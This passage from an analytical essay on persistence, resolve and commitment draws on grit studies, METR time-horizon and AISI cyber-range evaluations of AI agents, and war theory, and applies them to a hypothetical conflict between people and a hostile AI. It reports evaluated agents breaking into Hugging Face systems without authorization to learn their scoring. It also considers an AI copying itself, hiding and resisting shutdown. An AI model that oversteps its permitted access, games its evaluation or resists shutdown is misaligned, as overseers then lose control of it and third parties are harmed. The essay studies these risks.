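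The Hermès family learned quickly as a defender. Once it had locked up a majority of the shares, LVMH had almost no chance of gaining control by buying more. In such contests, as in the Go experiments where both sides retrained, the outcome depends on which side learns more from each failure, so the attacker benefits most from failures that the defender never notices.

### Grit

Psychologists have studied persistence mostly under the name **grit**, which Angela Duckworth, who popularized the idea, defines as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. They measure it with a short questionnaire in which people rate themselves against statements about finishing what they begin or changing interests.

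In 2019 Duckworth and colleagues published results for 11,258 cadets who had entered the US Military Academy at West Point over a decade. They compared cognitive ability, physical ability and grit, all measured before training began. Cognitive ability best predicted academic and military grades, while grit best predicted who would complete the gruelling initiation course. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* reports that grit also predicted graduation.

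This is largely because grades depend on the quality of a cadet's work, while completing a course depends mostly on not leaving it, which is close to a direct measure of persistence. West Point also selects its cadets partly on academic results, so nearly all of them are able, and differences in ability matter less than they would among people in general. The same goes for a 24-day selection course for American special forces, from which about half the candidates withdraw voluntarily. *The grit effect* reports that grit predicted who would complete it, after allowing for intelligence and fitness.

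Grit plays a smaller role in broader samples. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016), in *Much Ado About Grit*, combined 584 results from 88 samples totalling 66,807 people. Grit had only a moderate correlation with performance and with not dropping out. It overlapped so heavily with conscientiousness, a long-established personality trait that includes diligence and self-discipline, that it was doubtful whether the questionnaire measured anything new. The questions about perseverance predicted performance better than those about keeping the same interests. This fits the definition of persistence used here, which allows an agent to change its means.

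Lechner and colleagues (2019), in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, studied a broad sample of German workers. Grit's association with income and job prestige was about a third as strong as cognitive ability's. Grit was associated with taking professional courses about as strongly as cognitive ability was, and more strongly with working overtime. Grit was therefore more useful for predicting how much people did than for predicting their income or prestige.

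Few of these outcomes involve an opponent. The instructors at West Point make the course hard for everybody, but they don't redesign it to defeat a particular cadet who persists, so *q* is low, and persistence should help most when *q* is low. Income and prestige are closer to a contest, since applicants compete for jobs, and cognitive ability had the larger effect on them. (The Swedish conscription data show the opposite, but their noncognitive score covered several traits besides persistence.) None of the studies followed people who lost to an opponent and tried again.

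### The half-life of an AI agent

A long task reverses the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Where one success was enough before, one unrepaired mistake is now enough to lose.

Researchers measure how well AI agents cope with this by their **time horizon**, the length of task they complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, however long the AI takes. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and found that the 50 percent horizon of the best systems had been doubling about every seven months.

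The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation of how success falls as tasks get longer. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If *h* is the agent's half-life, it completes a task of length *t* with probability

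2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life is the same thing as the 50 percent horizon. An agent that has an even chance of doing Monday's work has a one in four chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 80 percent horizon, one sets the formula equal to 0.8, which gives

*t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 *h*

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The 99 percent horizon should be about a seventieth.

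Ord took the good fit of this model as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps, where failing any one means failing the task, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Under this model, if an agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its half-life grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), because only the unrepaired errors cause it to fail. An agent that repaired nine errors in ten would have ten times the horizon of one that made just as many mistakes and repaired none. When Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs, they found that newer systems were much better at adapting after a mistake, while an older one had tended to repeat the action that hadn't worked.

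### Testing the model

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, so Ord's factor of about three was already slightly optimistic. Anthropic's later models are a harder test. The last column gives METR's estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
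| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | about 4 h |

The first two rows use METR's original tasks. The other rows use the larger suite, which METR (2026) also used to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models.

The formula fits Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 badly. Both could do some very long tasks, but they were less reliable on short ones than an agent with a constant failure rate would be. Mythos Preview fits better, though its real gap from the formula could be wider than it appears. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound for the model's 50 percent horizon, because the suite had too few tasks long enough to make it fail.

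These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the lower end, Ord's formula would predict an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes, close to the estimated value. For Opus 4.6, which METR later put at about 12 hours, the interval was 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR staff member who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

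The 27-minute figure may also result from which tasks were used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. In that range, a tiny change in an agent's success rate can move its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task is

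exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the scale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over time when *k* is below 1, so with a *k* below 1, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is only about 15 percent of the 50 percent horizon, so the 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes. Ord had expected this model's *k* to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when it wasn't.

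### Do agents get safer as they go?

A falling failure rate may be evidence of persistence, because agents improve as they work and recover from trouble, but it can also arise without either, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. It completes 73 percent of one-hour tasks, 45 percent of four-hour tasks and 36 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its apparent failure rate drops from 27 percent in the first hour to about 6 percent an hour between the fourth and the eighth, only because its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind.

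Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out this explanation, however much data they rest on. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If every task has its own constant failure rate, an agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row exactly as often as it completes a two-hour task once. In METR's older data, the five leading models succeeded twice in a row on the same task more often than this predicts, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if errors piled up.

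Zhao heavily qualifies this result. It depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and it disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that people had been timed on. It may also mean only that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. Settling the question would require giving agents the same task cut to several different lengths.

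The repeated runs are better evidence about the value of trying again. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases, a system's runs at a given task either all succeeded or all failed. Independent runs would have agreed about 60 percent of the time. An agent that has failed at a task is therefore quite likely to fail again if someone restarts it, as in the example of the weakness that may not exist, and the formula for independent attempts will overstate what it gains from 50 tries. To benefit from repetition, an AI would need to vary its method or work with AIs that fail at different things.

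### Horizons outside the test suite

The METR tasks also make it easier to continue after failure than a contest would. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every answer, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves another agent. An AI can try something, see that it failed and try something else without giving an opponent time to act.

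Horizons appear to be much shorter in ordinary work, even without opponents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He estimates the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

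Part of this gap comes from a difference in whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem. A specialist in the same code might be up to ten times as fast, so a task that counts as 16 minutes inside OpenAI could count as over two hours on METR's scale. That still leaves a gap of threefold or more, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work, where it is often unclear what counts as success.

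METR's newest results, from November 2026, fit this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. On tasks like this, an agent often can't tell that it has failed, so it can't persist sensibly.

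### More runs and larger budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured how much agents gain from more runs and more computing. Its test range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI counts the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

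In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, each of ten runs had a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range, in 3 of the 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The number of steps completed was still rising when the budget ran out, and AISI expected further progress with a larger budget.

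A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, up from three for the earlier version. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, finished it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, Mythos Preview's improvement could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs.

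If the runs were independent, an attacker who could afford five would have an 83 percent chance of finishing the first range at least once with the earlier version, and a 99 percent chance with the later one. But the ranges have no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended system. As an illustration, if defenders shut the attacker out after half of all failed runs, the chances would fall to 46 and 75 percent. The later version's chance falls less because it needs fewer attempts.

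An agent with a larger budget keeps what it has already found out, which it would lose in a second run. On AISI's shorter tasks, which normally have a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest every time. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. New runs under the old limit might have kept failing in the same way. AISI also found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so here persistence adds to ability, but a weak model mostly stays stuck even with a huge budget.

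Extra effort helps less in other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs on long professional tasks. Agents that completed about 80 percent of the tasks in the first version completed roughly a tenth as many in this one. Taking more steps didn't lead to more finished tasks, and near the top of the range each additional percentage point required about ten times as many tokens as before. One possible reason is that an intruder finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, while an agent that has misunderstood a spreadsheet may continue for hours without noticing the mistake.

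### Losing the goal

An agent that never tires can still fail to persist if it forgets what it was trying to do or takes up something else. **Goal drift** is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then put them under pressure to pursue competing ones. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens, and the researchers concluded that their test was too simple to find the limits of a model that strong.

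*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) looked for breakdowns over much longer runs. A language model ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Each decision was easy, and the better models usually made money. But every model had runs that went wrong. The model would misread a delivery date or forget an order, and then sometimes get stuck in a loop of irrelevant actions and rarely recover. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

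Both studies used models that are now old, and researchers have since made the tests longer. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and its Arena version has several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* has agents run machines at several sites and tracks their performance over time, because a final bank balance shows little about where they went wrong. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated company. The Arena comes closest of these to testing persistence under opposition, because a rival can undercut an agent that has lost track of its task.

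Drift would make a hostile AI less dangerous, because an agent that loses track of its goal after a week can't carry out a plan that takes a year. But an agent can also fail by holding on to its goal too firmly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation would score them. They had kept pursuing their assigned task well beyond what they were allowed to do.

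The agents were similar to each other and in contact, so whatever led one to join probably led many others. That makes the number less alarming than 700 separate decisions would be, but more alarming for anyone who expected some of the copies to hold back and spoil the attempt. OpenAI didn't establish that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

It is also unclear what the agents would have been willing to suffer for their goal. A person who tries again after ten defeats has usually given up money, time or safety to do so, and opponents can take this as a sign that the person will bear more. As far as anyone knows, a program that starts its eleventh attempt has given up nothing it values, so its persistence is poor evidence of resolve.

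## Resolve: willingness to bear costs

A side that is willing to sacrifice more can put more into a contest, so a weaker side that cares enough about winning may beat a stronger one that cares less. How far resolve can make up for a lack of ability depends on how much extra effort improves the chance of success, and on whether the determined side has any resources left to commit.

### An exchange rate between ability and resolve

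Economists often study this question with a model that Gordon Tullock developed to analyse lobbying. Two sides compete for a prize by putting in efforts *x* and *y*, which can be money, lives or anything else they would rather keep. The first side is *a* times as effective per unit of effort, so its chance of winning is

*ax* / (*ax* + *y*)

The prize is worth *V*₁ to the first side and *V*₂ to the second, in the same units as effort. These values represent resolve, because neither side would knowingly pay more than the prize is worth to it. After subtracting its costs, the first side expects to gain *V*₁ × *ax* / (*ax* + *y*) − *x*, and the second expects *V*₂ × *y* / (*ax* + *y*) − *y*. Each increases its effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brought in. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

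*aV*₁*y* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1 and *aV*₂*x* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1

It follows that *V*₁*y* = *V*₂*x*, so each side's effort is proportional to the value it places on the prize. The first side's chance of winning is therefore

*aV*₁ / (*aV*₁ + *V*₂)

Suppose the first side is four times as effective, but the prize is worth 100 to it and 400 to its opponent. It puts in 25 units of effort, the opponent puts in 100, and each wins half the time. If the prize were worth 400 to both, the more effective side would win 80 percent of the time.

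In this model, ability and resolve trade off one for one because the odds of winning rise in proportion to effort. If the odds rose only with the square root of effort, the more effective side in the first example would win two thirds of the time, because the opponent's extra effort would help it less.

A budget limit matters more. If the determined side wants to spend 100 units but has only 25, its opponent's best reply is about 19 units, and the opponent wins 75 percent of the time. With only 4 units, the determined side loses 90 percent of the time. Caring more about the prize wouldn't help the determined side, because it is already spending everything it has, and resolve can make up for a lack of ability only while a side has resources left to commit.

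### Waiting for the other side to quit

In Tullock's model each side chooses its effort once, but in a strike, a siege or a long war both sides can reconsider every day. The **war of attrition** models this situation. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised it for contests between animals. Both sides suffer losses each day the contest lasts, and the side that holds out longer takes the prize.

Suppose a day costs each side 1, and the prize is again worth 100 to one side and 400 to the other. If both know these values, the model has several equilibria. In one, both sides choose at random when to quit. A side will do this only if staying another day is exactly as good as leaving. Staying costs 1 and wins the prize if the opponent happens to quit that day. The side that values the prize at 100 is therefore indifferent only if its opponent has a 1 in 100 chance of quitting each day. For the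 side that values it at 400, that chance must be 1 in 400.

In this model, the side that wants the prize four times as much is also four times as likely to quit on any given day, because each side's quitting rate depends on how much its opponent wants the prize. The side that wants it more therefore gives way first about 80 percent of the time, which is hard to believe as a prediction about real contests.

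A little uncertainty about resolve reverses the result. Suppose each side has a 1 percent chance of being the type that never quits. Each day a side stays, it seems more likely to be that type. The more resolved side gains this reputation faster because an ordinary side in its position would quit at a higher rate. Its opponent would be certain after about 460 days that it was never going to quit, while the less resolved side would need about 1,840 days to be as convincing. In equilibrium, the less resolved side therefore gives up at the start about 97 percent of the time.

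When neither side knows what the prize is worth to the other, the uncertainty also helps the side with more resolve. If both draw their values from the same exponential distribution with an average of 100, a side that values the prize at *v* does best to wait *v*²/200 days. That is 50 days at a value of 100 and 800 days at a value of 400. The side with more resolve always wins because it waits longer.

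In this model, ability matters through its effect on the daily cost of fighting. The contest depends on the value each side places on the prize divided by its daily cost. If a people care four times as much about the prize as a strong army does, the army can even the contest by making each day four times as painful for them as for itself. But the attempt can also make them care more.

Sides can also test each other's resolve by running shared risks instead of waiting. Kenkel and Schram (2024) analyse nuclear crises that may escalate beyond anyone's control. They find that more resolved states generally accept more of this risk and do better. But if resolve also makes a state more willing to compete at lower levels of conflict, that state may choose less risky or less decisive measures, so caution in a crisis is weak evidence that a state will back down.

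### Why the stronger side may care less

France withdrew from Algeria and the United States from Vietnam, though both had more than enough soldiers to go on fighting. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains these defeats by what each side stood to lose.

The insurgents had no means of invading France or the United States, so neither country's survival depended on winning. The insurgents faced occupation, so the war was total for them, while for the foreign power it was limited and had to compete with the government's other priorities. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. As the war's burden grew without a victory in sight, more people at home asked why they should bear it. Their quarrel with the war's supporters added to that burden, and eventually the side that wanted to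 leave prevailed.

On this account the insurgents can succeed without winning battles, as long as they avoid destruction, by hiding in forests, mountains or among a friendly population, and keep inflicting losses. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese destroyed a force that made up only 3 percent of the French troops in Indochina, but the French government could no longer mobilise support for continuing the war. The communist Tet offensive of 1968 was a defeat by body count, yet the American president decided not to stand for another term, and his government refused the military's request for more men for the first time.

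In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital, partly by torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the army's methods helped turn people in France against the war, as did the growing burden the war placed on them. France had deployed 400,000 men by the end. In 1962, seven and a half years after a French minister said that war was the only possible negotiation, President de Gaulle conceded everything the rebels had first demanded, and a large majority of French voters supported him.

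In Tullock's model, Mack's claim means that *V*₁, the value the stronger side places on winning, falls as *a*, its relative effectiveness, rises. A country so strong that its opponent can't threaten it has little reason to suffer for victory. If a side is ten times as effective and therefore cares a tenth as much, its greater effectiveness doesn't improve its chance of winning.

Mack didn't expect this to happen in every small war. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it thought its security depended on both countries and it acted too quickly for opposition to build up at home. He accepted that dictatorships are less exposed to public discontent, but thought their elites would still quarrel over the cost. When he finished the article, Portugal was a dictatorship fighting three colonial wars. A coup in Lisbon in the spring of 1974 brought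 in a government that no longer insisted on keeping the colonies. Deriglazova (2014) made a similar case in *Great Powers, Small Wars*, attributing the defeats of great powers since 1945 to weakening political will at home.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

Mack had only a handful of recent wars to go on. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft assembled about 200, first in an article and then in a book, both titled *How the Weak Win Wars*. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's score to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if that score was still at least five times its opponent's. By this measure, the United States was ahead of North Vietnam by 49 to 1 (Arreguín-Toft 2001).

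In the book, Arreguín-Toft reports that the strong side won 71.5 percent of the wars between 1800 and 2003. Its record worsened steadily:

| Wars beginning in | Number of wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

These figures overstate how successful the weak were. The article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures by the strong side, including the Korean War. Its measure of power multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a country with a little over three times as many of each as its opponent counts as ten times as powerful.

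The measure also ignores training and technology. The article lists Japan's victory over China in 1895 and Israel's over its Arab neighbours in 1967 as wars that the strong side lost. These wars show that a better army can beat a much larger one, but they provide little evidence about whether the more resolved side wins.

Which side counts as the winner can also depend on when the count stops. According to the publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book, his theory explains how the United States won its war in Afghanistan within months, where the Soviet Union had failed after a decade. The Taliban retook the country in 2021. If Mack is right, a strong side's early victories should be the hardest to judge, because its opponent may just be waiting.

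### Strategy as a rival explanation

Arreguín-Toft bases one of his three objections to Mack on the decline in the table. If a large advantage in power makes the strong side care less, it should have done so in 1820 as much as in 1970. Another objection is that Mack's argument doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly while others last for years.

Third, strong states often care a great deal about small wars. Britain fought the Boers in 1899 because it thought losing control of the Cape would endanger India, and with it the whole empire. American leaders thought abandoning South Vietnam would ruin their credibility everywhere. They limited the war because they feared China would enter. North Vietnam's determination came partly from anger at the American bombing. On this view, how much each side cared had little to do with which was stronger.

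Arreguín-Toft argues that results depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A **direct** strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as when two armies meet in battle. An **indirect** strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will. The weak side does this through guerrilla war, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, which means systematic attacks on civilians and other violations of the laws of war, including most strategic bombing.

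If both sides fight directly or both fight indirectly, nothing protects the weak side from its opponent's strength, and it should lose quickly. If one fights directly and the other indirectly, the strong side's attacks are mostly ineffective. A regular army can't find the guerrillas, for example, or bombing makes a population more defiant. The war then drags on, and the strong side's public and leaders, who expected an easy victory, lose patience.

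The article reports that the strong side won 76 percent of wars in which the approaches matched and 37 percent of those in which they differed. The book gives 77 and 37 percent. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.7 years on average, and the others lasted 4.9. The share of wars with differing approaches rose from 6 percent in the first half of the 19th century to 22 percent after 1950. Arreguín-Toft thinks this is because the great powers prepared for tank warfare in Europe while insurgents elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods.

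He tests the theory against Mack's using the Vietnam War, which he divides into four contests. The United States won the battles between regular units and the campaign to kill or capture the guerrillas' leaders. It lost the bombing campaign against the North and failed to defeat the guerrillas with regular troops. He agrees with Mack that domestic opposition finally forced the Americans out but, unlike Mack, he thinks such opposition matters only when victory takes much longer than people expected.

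The two explanations are therefore related, because the choice of strategy decides how long a war lasts, and differences in resolve take time to have an effect. A six-week war is over before either public reaches the limit of what it would bear.

### What the data can support

Strategy and resolve are also hard to separate because guerrilla war takes resolve. Guerrillas leave their farms, families and towns in enemy hands. Arreguín-Toft mentions that French leaders considered guerrilla war in 1870, after Prussia had beaten their army, but surrendered when they faced the loss of Paris. The Boers chose to fight on as guerrillas in 1900, trusting the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps. If only determined peoples choose guerrilla war, part of what looks like the effect of strategy may be the effect of determination. The article's statistics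 don't include a measure of resolve, so they can't separate the two effects.

The most important part of the sample is also small. The two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the wars in the article's appendix, and the strong side failed to win 14 of them. Surprisingly, the appendix lists France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the Vietnam War as wars of matching approaches, though a footnote puts Vietnam in the other group. Reclassifying these four would make the theory fit better, but it would also show how much the result depends on one researcher's judgement about each war.

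Mismatched strategies don't account for most of the recent failures either. The appendix lists 23 wars that began in 1950 or later and that the strong side didn't win. The two sides used opposite approaches in seven of them and matching approaches in twelve, and Arreguín-Toft lacked the information to classify the other four. Even when approaches matched, the strong side won only 18 of 30 wars in this period, or 60 percent, compared with 76 percent over the two centuries. Some factor besides the growing number of mismatches therefore made strong states less successful.

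The political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson proposed in 2009 that mechanisation made states more likely to lose to insurgents. A 19th-century army lived off the land, so its soldiers had to deal with local people and learned who they were. An army that moves in vehicles and brings its own supplies learns much less about them, so it can't reward or punish the right people. In 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, states with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupiers were also more likely to lose, as Mack would have expected. Researchers still disagree about whether mechanisation has the effect Lyall and Wilson proposed.

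Patricia Sullivan, another political scientist, studied the aims of major powers in their wars and interventions since 1945. An army can seize territory or overthrow a government by force alone, but a government will stop helping rebels only if it decides to comply. Sullivan argued that military strength mainly determines whether the first kind of aim succeeds. Aims that require compliance, she argued, depend mainly on how much suffering the target will accept, which strong states can't observe in advance and tend to underestimate. As she predicted, major powers failed more often at these aims.

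Sullivan's distinction helps reconcile the other findings. Resolve decides a contest when one side needs the other to give in, but it matters much less when one side can simply take what it wants.

### Measuring resolve before the result

Explanations based on resolve can easily become circular. For example, people conclude that North Vietnam was more resolved because it won, then explain its victory by its resolve. SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, defines resolve as "the ability to stand firm while others back down". If that were the whole definition, whoever stood firm would be more resolved, and no evidence could show otherwise. The broad definition of intelligence, under which the winner is always more intelligent, has the same flaw.

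Mack avoided the problem by inferring resolve from which side could invade the other, something visible before the war. But the inferences were inaccurate, as the British and American examples show.

Kertzer tried to measure resolve more directly. His *Resolve in international politics* (2019) treats it as the product of situation and temperament. The situation includes what is at stake and the costs of fighting. The relevant traits, according to a notice of his 2016 book on the subject, include patience, self-control, attitudes to risk and concern for honour. In a laboratory experiment and a survey of a representative sample of Americans, he varied the situation in a hypothetical military intervention. He measured participants' traits separately, with non-political questions, so that their opinions of the intervention could not influence the results.

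Stakes and personal traits both mattered, and they interacted, so the same costs discouraged some people more than others. The traits were largely the ones psychologists use to explain willpower in everyday life. Kertzer then studied military interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003, again measuring stakes and traits independently of the result, and found that resolve still helped to explain the outcomes.

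This answers the charge of circularity in principle. But survey participants lose nothing by supporting a costly war. A country's resolve also depends on how its institutions combine the views of many people, a subject Kertzer lists for further research.

Governments have to estimate an opponent's resolve during a conflict, with much worse information than is available afterwards. Kertzer and his colleagues asked members of the public and 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament to judge which of two countries was more likely to stand firm. The countries' descriptions varied in military strength, stakes, past behaviour and other respects. Politicians and the public weighed these details very similarly. Their agreement shows that experience in office doesn't change these judgements much, but not that the judgements are right.

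American planners in the Vietnam War wrongly assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South once its losses passed some level, and they spent years looking for that level. By 1967, according to Arreguín-Toft, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that reaching it would mean something close to genocide.

### If neither side can go home

Early in a conflict with a hostile AI, people would control nearly all the money, machines and territory. They would be in the position of France or the United States, and an AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be in that of the insurgents. It would need somewhere to hide, perhaps in a country that refused to cooperate or among businesses that depended on the AI.

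Unlike the French in Algeria, people facing an AI capable of taking over would have their survival at stake, so by Mack's argument their resolve should be nearly unlimited. But Mack also stressed that resolve depends on what people believe is at stake. Shutting down widely used AI systems would be very expensive for companies and their customers long before everyone agreed that there was a danger. Those who doubted the danger would ask why they should bear the expense, much as critics of the Vietnam War did. People's resolve could therefore be weakest early on, when their advantage in resources is greatest.

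How much loss or risk an AI would accept depends on whether shutdown would defeat its goals. If it would, and the AI had no other way to pursue them, it might accept almost any risk to avoid being switched off. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI has goals that shutdown would defeat. Some models never back down in simulated conflicts, but they lose nothing real by refusing.

If the AI became the stronger side, people could hide and resist, but they might lack several things that helped the Vietnamese and Algerians. Mack's mechanism requires the stronger side to have a public that cares about casualties and can change its government's policy. An AI would lose machines rather than people, and its copies might never disagree about whether to continue. Guerrillas also depend on some restraint by the enemy. Arreguín-Toft finds that barbarism can defeat guerrillas but makes it impossible to govern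 them afterwards. That would deter an AI only if it still needed people to run power stations and factories.

Sullivan's distinction supports the same conclusion, because willingness to suffer gives a side little protection against an opponent that can reach its aim by force alone. To stop an AI, people need only seize or disable the computers it runs on. An AI that controlled enough of the world's infrastructure could likewise prevent people from interfering without persuading them to accept it.

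Above all, France could leave Algeria without threatening its own survival. Mack saw that the wars would have gone differently if the stronger side had been unable to leave. He expected white settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa to be in many ways more formidable opponents than the far more powerful colonial states, because they had nowhere to withdraw to and would accept few limits on the use of force. Both groups eventually gave up power, Rhodesia's in 1980 and South Africa's in 1994, through negotiated settlements that let them survive defeat and either stay as citizens or emigrate.

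People fighting for survival could not accept defeat, and an AI facing deletion might not be able to either. If both sides value victory equally, the values cancel out of Tullock's formula and the more effective side wins with probability *a* / (*a* + 1). The outcome then depends on ability and the resources each side has left. The weaker sides won in Vietnam and Algeria partly because their opponents could survive defeat. To recreate that condition, people would have to make defeat bearable for the AI, for example by promising to store a model that accepts shutdown instead of deleting it, and the AI would have to believe them.

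## Commitment: binding oneself in advance

People could easily make and then break a promise to store a defeated AI instead of deleting it, so the AI would have reason to doubt them. They could make the promise more believable by giving up the power to break it, for example by depositing copies of the model with several governments that distrust each other. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up options can win a contest, because once an opponent knows that the other side can't back down, only the opponent can prevent disaster.

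### A game of chicken

Two drivers, Ada and Ben, race towards each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves loses face. The table gives Ada's result first and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ada swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ada goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ben thinks Ada will go straight with probability *q*, going straight earns him (1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average, and swerving earns him −*q*. These are equal when *q* is 1/10, so he should swerve if he thinks *q* is higher. If neither driver can commit, one equilibrium is for each to go straight 10 percent of the time. They then crash in one game out of 100, and each averages −0.1.

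Now suppose Ada pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches. Ben will lose 1 if he swerves and 10 if he doesn't, so he swerves and Ada gains 1. She has fewer options than before and is no better at driving.

If Ben throws out his own wheel at the same moment, both lose 10, although either would have swerved after seeing the other do it first. The contest has only moved earlier, to when each driver has to guess whether the other is about to commit. With these numbers, a driver who can't see the other car should keep the wheel if the chance that the other driver is throwing theirs out is more than about 11 percent.

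### What makes a commitment work

Ada's commitment works because it is irreversible, Ben sees it, he believes it, and she makes it before he does.

If she has a spare wheel under the seat, Ben may drive on to find out whether she will use it. If he is looking away when she throws out the real wheel, she has taken on all the danger and gained nothing. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically, but hasn't yet told anyone. The real Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Dead Hand, and also kept it secret. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), it used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker.

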